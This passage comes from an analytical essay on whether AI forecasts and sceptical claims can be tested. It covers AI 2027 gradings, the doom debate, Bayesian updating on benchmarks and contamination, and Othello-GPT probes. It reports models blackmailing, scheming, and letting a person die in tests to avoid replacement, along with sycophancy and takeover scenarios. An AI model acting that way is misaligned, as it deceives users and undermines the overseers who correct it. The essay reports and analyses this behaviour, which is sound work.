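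Whether Amodei was right about how much code AI writes depends on the measure, which he hadn't specified. Taylor does not accept the number of lines as the relevant measure, but a defender of Amodei might. Musk's forecast shows how even a dated claim can avoid refutation. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". In late 2026 the best models still misread pictures that give people little trouble. Each forecast can fail, but if the date is postponed by a year every time, the series as a whole is no easier to refute than a forecast that superintelligence will arrive "some day".

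Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had predicted much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

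Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better with a forecast about scaling. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. He says they have so far. Unlike de Freitas's claim, this forecast has a date, though Todd would still need a measure of "working" for each source.

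Taylor and Todd can both be right, because they scored different people. Taylor's forecasters volunteered bold claims, while many of Todd's were answering questions someone else had set. Marking a forecast "false" also doesn't show how far off it was. McLau's 60% forecast missed by about nine months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

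### The grading of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed forecast of rapid progress, is a scenario that follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month. During 2027, AI takes over the company's coding and then becomes superintelligent. In one of the two endings it goes on to destroy humanity, so Kokotajlo and colleagues are optimists only about the speed of progress. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though their median dates were later.

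Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* how they use such a scenario. They write down a detailed course of events, wait, and check whether reality is roughly following it. If so, they estimate how fast, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% of the predicted pace.

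The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was predicted to reach $500 billion in June but did so in October. The length of coding task that models can complete reliably grew at 104% of the pace implied by the forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace on the published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo report both figures, but 66% is fairer because readers in 2025 had only the graph.

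The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate the result. They published both figures and their reason for choosing the lower one.

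They then recalculated the scenario's future dates at 65% of its original pace. The scenario came out in April 2025, and its rise from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months later, in January 2027. At the slower pace, 21 months becomes about 32, which moves the start to late 2027 and the end to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power to slow, so they pushed the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

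This method works well for correcting a forecast but poorly for refuting one, because a slow year only lowers the estimated pace and moves the dates later. The scenario as a whole fails only if events take a different direction, and Lifland and Kokotajlo give no rule for recognising that. They also graded their own work, and many of their qualitative verdicts are loose, such as "this seems fairly accurate". They do acknowledge that one long passage on how models are trained was already true when they published it.

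A later note on Lifland and Kokotajlo's article raises the estimate to about 75% as of July 2026. The fuller grading that August, in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts it at roughly 70 to 90%. The two gradings aren't directly comparable because the second dropped some older predictions, including the badly missed SWE-bench forecast and the late-2025 forecasts of computing power. The update also reports clear failures. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario said. The biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters wonder whether they chose the wrong survey to measure this, since AI seems much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but if a sceptic questioned a measure after a failed prediction, critics of AI scepticism would call it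 moving the goalposts.

In November 2026 the group was surprised in the other direction, by evidence of faster progress than it had forecast. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7, which put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this result less than a 4% chance. They acknowledged this, began looking for the model's mistake, and moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to 2027.

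The scenario's writers had moved their dates later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The writers do change their forecasts in response to evidence, but none of this grading tests the ending in which everyone dies.

### The charge against predictions of catastrophe

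Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives an AI strange motives that its makers did not intend and cannot predict, and that a powerful enough AI will pursue those motives at humanity's expense.

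In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the main case that this argument is untestable. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and open by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training works should make testable predictions about the systems people are training now, and that if it makes predictions only about superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence, which they say would be unreasonable.

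Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without a specific reason.

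Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix to their book. It lists cases such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in a test, ChatGPT becoming absurdly flattering after an update, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this is what one would expect of a mind with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider all of this behavior distinctly human, since people also blackmail and flatter each other, and some admire Hitler.

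But the label "human" can be made to fit results as easily as "alien" can. Models learn from a vast record of human behaviour, so nearly anything a model does will resemble something in that record, and Barnett and colleagues don't say what an alien drive would look like. S.K.'s point-by-point reply, in *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, proposes a possible example, in which a version of GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post about it on Reddit. Even this may not settle the question, because people have started stranger cults.

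The essay also makes two complaints that conflict. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no predictions about current systems, but also that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely observe. If the second complaint is right, the theory does make a prediction, and the evidence so far counts against it. They could reply that the theory's defenders refuse to accept this implication, but that is a criticism of the defenders rather than the theory.

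### End points and paths

One defence of these claims is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that they will lose.

These examples show that such knowledge is possible, but not that anyone has it about AI. Physicists are confident about the atom because they have measured huge numbers of similar ones, and people are confident that a chess program will beat a beginner because such programs have beaten a great many. Knowing an end point also usually allows some predictions along the way. An astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where to point a telescope next week to see it.

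Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, which predates the Mechanize essay, argues against the idea that the more easily refuted claim is the more scientific one. Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it always lands heads. The second theory is easier to refute, because a single tail would refute it while no single toss could refute the first, but that is no reason to assume a coin found in the street always lands heads.

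His main example is an investment scheme that has paid back 144% of the original investment to everyone who withdrew after two years. Its spokesman says that no one could doubt the next payment without elaborate theories about the owner's hidden motives. But a fraudster would also pay early investors to attract more, so the payments are about equally likely whether the scheme is honest or fraudulent, and are little evidence for either.

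The analogies with the investment scheme and the cookies have the same structure. In both, good behaviour so far fits either a good or a bad motive. People judge the motive from their knowledge that poisoned cookies are very rare and that schemes with fantastic returns are often frauds. There is no comparable record of superintelligent AIs, good or bad, so choosing either analogy mostly assumes the conclusion.

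Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a related complaint about "P(doom)", the probability people give to AI wiping out humanity. It contrasts P(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 estimate, based on London's death records, that 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat Graunt's calculation, and the lack of a similar one behind P(doom) is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, whether it is 1% or 90%.

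### Waiting for the test

Another defence is that nobody can wait for the decisive observation, because if an AI kills everyone, no one will be left to change their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, and that the methods then have to work the first time on one that could. S.K. adds that no existing model could take over the world, so a scheming model would behave as well as a well-meaning one, and the lack of attempts so far is weak evidence about what a stronger model would do.

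People who predict catastrophe can fairly answer the complaint that nobody catches AIs plotting by saying that good behaviour in weak models shows little. But then they can't count every episode of bad behaviour as strong support. If blackmail in a test is evidence for the theory that AIs have alien drives, then a new model that never blackmails anyone in the same test is at least weak evidence against it.

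Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AIs too weak to conquer the world and AIs that could. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control only in some circumstances, giving people time to notice problems and fix them. They point out that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this process. This is evidence that fixing problems as they appear works on weak systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares could accept. But it can't show that the period will be long, or that people would find the faults in time if a system could hide them.

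### Nearer predictions

People who expect catastrophe can still make predictions about weaker models, and some have. *AI 2027* predicted that in late 2025 OpenBrain's model would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear. In a few artificial demonstrations, it would lie more seriously, for example by hiding evidence that it had failed at a task. In ordinary use, there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die.

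The prediction about flattery came true within weeks, when OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT fawn over its users. This was easy to predict because researchers already knew that models flatter. The prediction about lying in demonstrations also held up. Testers caught Claude Opus 4 scheming in 2025, and several models let a person die in an invented scenario to avoid being replaced.

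The reassuring prediction did worst. Lifland and Kokotajlo call the MechaHitler incident of July 2025 a possible counterexample to it. They had excluded cases in which users encouraged the behaviour, and users were partly responsible for this one. But S.K. traces the incident to an instruction, apparently from xAI's staff, that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. The prediction therefore probably failed, because users were not the only cause.

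Most of these results don't help to decide between those who predict catastrophe and their critics, because many people who expect AI to turn out well also expected models to flatter and cheat. Matthew Barnett, for example, expected "AI 2027" to look roughly correct until around 2029, in a 2025 forecast that Taylor records. A more useful test would be one for which the two sides predict different results. If Barnett and colleagues are right, serious deception should become rarer as models improve, even in situations unlike those in training. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, fixes should keep failing in new situations, and the failures should get worse as models become more capable. Neither side has quantified these predictions.

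### Claims with and without a date

The demand for testable claims applies to everyone, but the form of a claim determines what can count against it.

| Form | Example | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will happen by a date | An AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | The date passes without it | It happens in time |
| It will happen some day | Scale will fix this failure | Nothing | It happens |
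| It will not happen by a date | No year of US economic growth above 15% from 2025 to 2029 (Barnett) | It happens in time | The date passes without it |
| It will never happen | AI will never understand language | It happens | Nothing |

By Popper's asymmetry, a single success would confirm an optimist's claim that AI will do a task "some day" and refute a sceptic's claim that it "never" will, but no number of failures could do the reverse. When AI keeps improving, a sceptic who said "never" about a definite task therefore takes the greater risk and deserves some credit for it. A sceptic who said AI would never understand deserves that credit only if they named a test for understanding.

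Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, spread evenly over the period. After ten years without a catastrophe, half of that 80% has been ruled out, and the probability should fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. Someone who expects the danger to begin only when an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity doesn't have to lower their estimate after the same ten years if no such AI has appeared. Their view is consistent, but they can't cite those ten years as evidence for it.

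In practice, the claim that AI will never kill everyone is no easier to test than the prediction that it will. A single event would refute it, but nobody would survive to use the refutation. Evidence can show either optimists or those who predict catastrophe to be wrong in time only on smaller predictions, such as whether the next generation of models will deceive users less often than the last.

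## How far a contrary benchmark result should move a belief

A prediction about the next model can fail without showing that the view behind it is wrong. The person who made it should usually become less sure of that view, but opponents shouldn't expect them to abandon it. Changing one's degree of belief in response to evidence is called updating, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### One test, with and without a leak

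In the odds form that Gilestro used, the rule is

odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds beforehand

Suppose a sceptic gives a probability of 0.2 that a model has some general ability, such as reasoning about everyday physical situations. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If a model with the ability would pass a certain test with probability 0.9, and a model without it with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A pass therefore raises the odds to 0.25 × 9, or 2.25, and the probability to 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

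The sceptic should now think the model probably has the ability, but may reasonably keep a 31% doubt. Someone who started at 2% would reach only 16% after the same pass. Both have followed the rule and multiplied their odds by nine. They still disagree because they held different beliefs before the test, so arguing about the test won't resolve their disagreement.

Now suppose there is an even chance that the questions leaked into the training data, and that a model without the ability passes leaked questions 90% of the time. Its overall chance of passing is

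0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The same pass now raises the odds to 0.45 and the probability to only 0.31. A model with a slightly lower score may therefore deserve more trust if its score depends less on contamination, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues.

The pass should also make the sceptic more suspicious that the questions leaked. A model is more likely to pass if they did, so the probability of a leak rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Logic alone could not settle Duhem's problem, but probabilities let the sceptic adjust both the claim and the auxiliary assumption that the questions had not leaked.

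Researchers can also estimate the chance of a leak instead of guessing it. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, uses the same rule, multiplying the prior odds of contamination by a likelihood ratio calculated from test data. Its method gives only an upper limit on that ratio, and therefore on the probability of contamination. A low limit is good evidence that the questions did not leak, but a high limit doesn't show that they did.

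### What a second test adds

After the doubtful pass, the sceptic can write new questions that the model cannot have seen. The table shows how the belief changes in each case.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the first test, with no chance of a leak | 9 | 0.69 |
| Pass on the first test, with an even chance of a leak | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| After the doubtful pass, another pass on questions from the same source | 1.1 | 0.33 |
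| After the doubtful pass, a pass on fresh questions | 9 | 0.80 |
| After the doubtful pass, a fail on fresh questions | 0.11 | 0.05 |

More questions from the same source add very little, because if one set leaked, the other probably did too. No number of passes on them could raise the belief above one third. Let λ be the chance of a leak. A model with the ability passes n tests in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. A model without it does so with probability at least λ × 0.9ⁿ, because it passes just as often if the questions leaked. The likelihood ratio for any run of passes therefore cannot exceed 1/λ. That limit is 2 for a 50% chance of a leak and 20 for a 5% chance, so the sceptic learns more by investigating the leak than by asking more questions from the same source.

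Mathematics contests have new questions every year. In March 2025, a team of scientists tested six leading models on the problems from the USA Math Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, within hours of the contest ending. Experts graded the proofs, and no model scored above 5%. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, took this as evidence against the models' supposed mathematical ability.

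In July, newer systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Davis and Marcus called this "awfully impressive" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), though they saw no reason yet to assume that the companies' undisclosed techniques would work on other kinds of problem. The March and July results don't conflict, because they concern different systems. Anyone who lowered their estimate of AI's mathematical ability after the March result should have raised it in July.

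### If passes count, failures must count too

Yudkowsky explains why in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before a test, take each belief one might hold afterwards and weight it by the probability of the result that would lead to it. The average must equal the belief one holds now. If H is the claim that the model has the ability, then

P(H) = P(H | pass) × P(pass) + P(H | fail) × P(fail)

In the example without a leak, the sceptic expects a pass with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A pass would raise the belief from 0.2 to 0.69, and a fail would lower it to 0.03. Weighted by the probabilities of a pass and a fail, the two updated beliefs must average to the original 0.2.

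A sceptic who expects a model to fail a benchmark should change their mind only a little if it fails, but a lot if it passes. If a pass would make them at all more confident that the model has the capability, a fail must make them at least slightly less confident.

Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, and they took a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Either inference can sound plausible on its own, but a good life can be evidence of guilt only if an evil life is evidence of innocence.

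The equation also shows that conceptual sceptics can't cite a model's mistakes as evidence that it lacks understanding. If no pass could be evidence of understanding, P(H | pass) equals P(H). As long as both results are possible, P(H | fail) must then equal P(H) too.

Enthusiasts who blame the prompt for every wrong answer, and so never lower their estimate of a model, have no grounds for raising it when the model answers correctly. Their examples of impressive answers are not evidence of its ability, even if the model is as good as they think.

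A sceptic who suspects a leak has to make a similar but smaller concession, which is to treat a fail as weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. With an even chance of a leak, a fail lowers the belief to 0.05, rather than to 0.03 with no chance of one. The possible leak makes the test worse at distinguishing models with the ability from models without it.

### Lakatos on patching a theory

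These calculations treat one result at a time, but people can defend a belief for years with a new excuse for each result. Lakatos judged such a series as a whole. In his account, scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of basic ideas and a protective belt of less fundamental ideas that connect the core to observations. Lecture slides by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), summarise Lakatos's advice as that scientists should change only the belt, and that each change should be progressive, which means that it extends the programme to more phenomena or makes it more precise.

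For Lakatos, a progressive change had to predict some new and unexpected fact, and at least some of these predictions had to come true. A programme was degenerating if its changes only fitted it to known results. Neptune and Vulcan were both new predictions, but astronomers found only Neptune.

A sceptic's hard core might be that language models have no model of the world, and the belt would include ideas about which tasks require one. When a language model succeeds at one of those tasks, the sceptic can remove that task from the list. The change is progressive if the revised list leads the sceptic to predict a failure nobody has looked for, and someone then finds it. It is degenerating if it only explains away an awkward result. An enthusiast's hard core might be that larger models will learn to reason, with a belt of ideas about why current ones fail. Those ideas should likewise lead to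 predictions about when a model will succeed.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend called Lakatos's method "anarchism in disguise". PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* reports his objection that Lakatos never told scientists they must abandon a degenerating programme for a progressive one. That is a fair criticism of using Lakatos's standard to decide when someone must give up a programme. The standard is more useful for judging an excuse when someone offers it.

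### When an excuse is legitimate

Other people can check a good excuse without already agreeing with whoever offers it. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and got four contradictory answers. In March GPT-3 answered sensibly, and some of its other answers seemed to improve overnight. Smith read that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to label data, and concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's bad answers by hand.

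Smith was wrong that OpenAI hired people to edit GPT-3's answers, but people could find that out. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson denied the claim and that Smith accepted his mistake. GPT-3's answers also varied by chance. One reader asked it several times whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, and got both good and bad advice.

The grounds for an excuse should also have been available before the result, because anyone who can choose the chance of a leak after seeing the score can keep almost any belief. In the worked example, the sceptic put the chance of a leak at 50% before seeing the score. If they had thought of a leak only after the pass and then put its chance at 95%, the likelihood ratio would have been about 1.05, and the pass would have raised the belief from 0.20 to only 0.21.

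An excuse can be valid even if nobody voiced it in advance. Lawsen pointed out only after the Apple experiment that some of its river-crossing puzzles were impossible, but they had been impossible all along. Davis and Marcus did state one of their criteria in advance. In April 2025 they wrote that the models' most important fault was claiming to have solved problems they hadn't. In July they applied that same criterion to the better result, asking whether the two gold-medal systems had given up on the one problem they missed or had invented an answer.

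An excuse is stronger still if it predicts something new. After the USA Math Olympiad results, the economist Kevin Bryan suggested that better prompts would have helped the models. Davis and Marcus agreed that prompts sometimes matter, but said that anyone who blames the prompts needs evidence. Bryan's suggestion is easy to test because it implies that a model should do better on new problems when given better prompts.

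In July, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer five of the six problems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by taking it through several steps, though they gave it hints on two of them. The model had averaged 13 points out of 42 in an outside test. Davis and Marcus reported this evidence themselves. The way people use a model can therefore matter a great deal, but the six models tested in March might still have done poorly with better prompts.

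### The 2022 exchange between Alexander and Marcus

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a set of short prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. One described putting two trophies on a table, adding another and counting the total. GPT-2 continued with "five trophies". Marcus called GPT-2 a monumental experiment to test whether a system can learn to think from large amounts of text, and wrote that "so far it has failed".

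GPT-3 came out that summer and got many such prompts right, so Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis wrote harder ones. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports the results of 157 tests. In one, the prompt described someone with a cold who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

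In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander was defending a bet that image generators would soon overcome their mistakes. In *My Bet*, he retested some of Marcus's prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar example for each one, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the original, and found no sign that it had. Davis and Marcus then reran their own prompts, including those that GPT-3 had got right in 2020. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* describes a 2023 test of GPT-4 on all the prompts from Alexander's post.

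| Prompts | Retested on | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 5 to 7, depending on strictness |
| 6 that GPT-3 had failed | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 4, plus half credit for one |
| 80 from the 2020 tests, passes and failures alike | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 40 (50%, up from 45%) |
| The 15 from Alexander's post | GPT-4, 2023 | 15 |

Alexander inferred that a larger model usually fixes whatever fault a critic finds, within a year or two. He stressed that Marcus might still be right that people have some kind of intelligence these models lack, since someone could correct ELIZA's sillier replies one by one without giving it any real intelligence. But none of the failures on Marcus's lists, he wrote, had shown what that missing intelligence was.

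In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that the important question was whether the general phenomena persisted, not what models did with "the specific strings" he and Davis had tested. He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to give a right answer. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because models still had trouble with physical, biological and social reasoning and with keeping track of objects. He added that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the data might have included his examples.

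### What each should have concluded

Marcus had good reason to treat GPT-3's passes as weaker evidence than GPT-2's failures. His prompts were new when GPT-2 was tested, but they were public by the time GPT-3 was, so they could have leaked into its training data. People could also check for such a leak, and Alexander had begun doing so.

But Marcus couldn't dismiss the passes completely, because he had used GPT-2's answers to particular strings as evidence against a whole approach to AI. If a wrong answer about trophies counted against that approach, a right answer had to count somewhat in its favour. He should have become less confident that the approach had failed, while still maintaining that the 2022 model was unreliable, a view the new score of 50% supported.

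Marcus also offered to bet that, within a day of getting full access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. When both sides expect a result, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should barely change either side's belief. Marcus conceded that GPT-4 might make fewer "absolute howlers per attempt", and a bet on that rate, using new prompts, would have been a better test.

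Alexander was right to expect that later models would repair most of the published failures, as GPT-4 did. But his method exaggerated how fast GPT-3 had improved. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that he had retested only GPT-3's earlier failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

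A model can also appear to have improved by chance. Suppose GPT-3's answers were random, with a 45% chance of being right each time. An unchanged model would then get 2.7 of any six prompts right on average, and at least four right about a quarter of the time. Real failures are more consistent than this, so Alexander's six prompts were some evidence of improvement, but not much.

Alexander also tried new wordings when he thought a prompt was unclear. One prompt asked where someone's keys were after they had left them in a pub and gone home. GPT-3 answered "in my purse", said "gone" when he reworded it, and got it right when he put it as a direct question. This shows that wording mattered, but retrying only the prompts a model gets wrong will make any model look better. Alexander should also have reworded the prompts GPT-3 got right, to see whether it then got any of them wrong.

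The results from the full set were also a weak measure of progress. With so few prompts, chance would often produce a difference of five percentage points, so the rerun can't distinguish a moderate improvement from none. The original prompts also weren't a fair sample, because Marcus and Davis had designed them to be difficult and left out those that a game running on GPT-3 handled well. They called the 2020 totals "essentially meaningless".

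### How many repaired failures are enough

The sceptic described earlier gives a probability of 0.2 that a model has the general ability. A single prompt is a weaker test than a whole exam, because even GPT-3 in 2020 got nearly half of Marcus and Davis's prompts right. If a model without the ability answers a new prompt correctly half the time, and a model with it does so 90% of the time, each right answer multiplies the sceptic's odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

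Three right answers in a row would raise the sceptic's belief to 0.59, and seven would raise it to 0.94. One wrong answer would cancel nearly three right ones. If Alexander's six prompts had been new, the four right answers and two wrong ones would have lowered the belief from 0.2 to about 0.1. The model had improved, but it made too many mistakes for a model with the ability.

GPT-4's 15 right answers would have been overwhelming evidence if the prompts had been new, but by 2023 the prompts had been public for at least nine months. If there was an even chance that they had leaked, and any model would get leaked prompts right 90% of the time, the sceptic's belief could not rise above one third, however many published failures GPT-4 corrected. If checks with similar prompts reduced the chance of a leak to 5%, the same 15 answers would raise the belief to 0.83. Seven right answers to new prompts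 would raise it further, but the prompts would have to be varied, because seven sums about trophies would mostly test one skill.

People discussing GPT-4's answers disagreed about how likely a leak was. One suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's questions deliberately. Another pointed out that the published articles mostly contained GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that merely copied its training data would not have learned good answers from them. Someone else reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well.

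Another commenter suggested a better test of Marcus's main claim. If some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark of them on which new models keep doing badly. Marcus's list of categories was a start, but he hadn't said how many new questions in each a model would have to get right before he changed his mind. He wrote only that he could retire if models ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world.

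Humanity's First Exam comes close to the benchmark the commenter wanted, and Kelly and colleagues have kept about 80% of its questions private. The best new models score high on it, which is much better evidence of improvement than Alexander's 15 prompts. But a question qualified if one earlier model answered it wrong once, so many of the questions may never have been hard for most models.

The exam can also test Marcus's distinction between a general phenomenon and particular strings. If a model lacks an ability, failing one question should make it much more likely to fail others that need the same ability. This link was weak among the 12 best models. When one of them made any mistake in a family of four related questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries, so most of these failures look like trouble with a particular question rather than the lack of a general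 ability. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once, and that question produced 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three together.

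## Evidence from inside the model

A model that answers three related questions correctly and fails the fourth may have a general method that went wrong once, or it may have learned three separate tricks. Researchers often can't tell which from scores alone. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by working out what a trained network computes. They can record every number inside the network while it answers a question, change some of those numbers, and let it continue.

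### What the surface-statistics claim predicts

Many sceptics say that language models rely only on surface statistics. On this view, a model has learned which words tend to go together but has no internal representation of what they describe. Because this is a claim about how the model works, it has implications for what researchers should find when they examine the model's internals.

Suppose a network learns from written records of a board game. If it relies only on surface statistics, it has learned which moves tend to follow which, and nothing inside it represents where the pieces are. Researchers might still find internal activity that happens to correlate with the pieces' positions, but changing that activity should not make the network choose moves that suit a different position.

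Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with Othello. Two players, one with black discs and the other with white, take turns placing a disc on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Because one move can flip discs in several directions, a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square.

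Li and colleagues trained a small GPT network, which they called Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of symbols, with a different symbol for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The network never received the rules, a picture of the board or any hint about which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

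The group also trained a network with one of the four possible opening moves excluded from its training games, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been reciting memorised games. It might still have been using subtler statistics about moves.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small separate program that learns from labelled examples to classify a square as empty, black or white. Its input is the activations, the numbers that one of the network's layers produces. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, but a more flexible kind misclassified only 1.7%.

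A flexible probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves in the activations. To test this, the group tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also carry such traces, and the probe's error rate was about 26%. Training the network had evidently made the board much easier to recover.

That still does not show that the network uses the board to choose its moves. To find out, the group changed the activations, x, until the probe reported a different colour on one square. They did this in small steps:

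x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They had to repeat the change in several layers because the later layers otherwise tended to restore the original disc. They then let the network finish its prediction and compared its top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it chose and the legal ones it missed.

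| Measurement | Othello-GPT | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Squares misread by the best linear probe | 20.4% | 27.6% in an untrained network |
| Squares misread by the best flexible probe | 1.7% | 26.2% in an untrained network |
| Errors per position after changing one disc | 0.12 | 2.68 if the predictions had not changed |
| The same, in positions no legal game can reach | 0.06 | 2.59 if the predictions had not changed |

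The intervention is much stronger evidence than the reading. The probe was trained only on discs, not on which moves are legal, yet changing what it read produced the right moves. The result in the last row is especially hard to explain by surface statistics, because no game in the training data could have contained those positions.

Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that listens to a game through a window and starts calling out legal moves. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

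Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a remaining objection, that a model can contain information about something without understanding it. An expert could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply partly by citing the interventions. But if someone changed the winds in a climate model so that a jet stream moved, its forecasts would change too. The interventions show that the network uses its record of the board, but they don't settle whether using such a record amounts to understanding.

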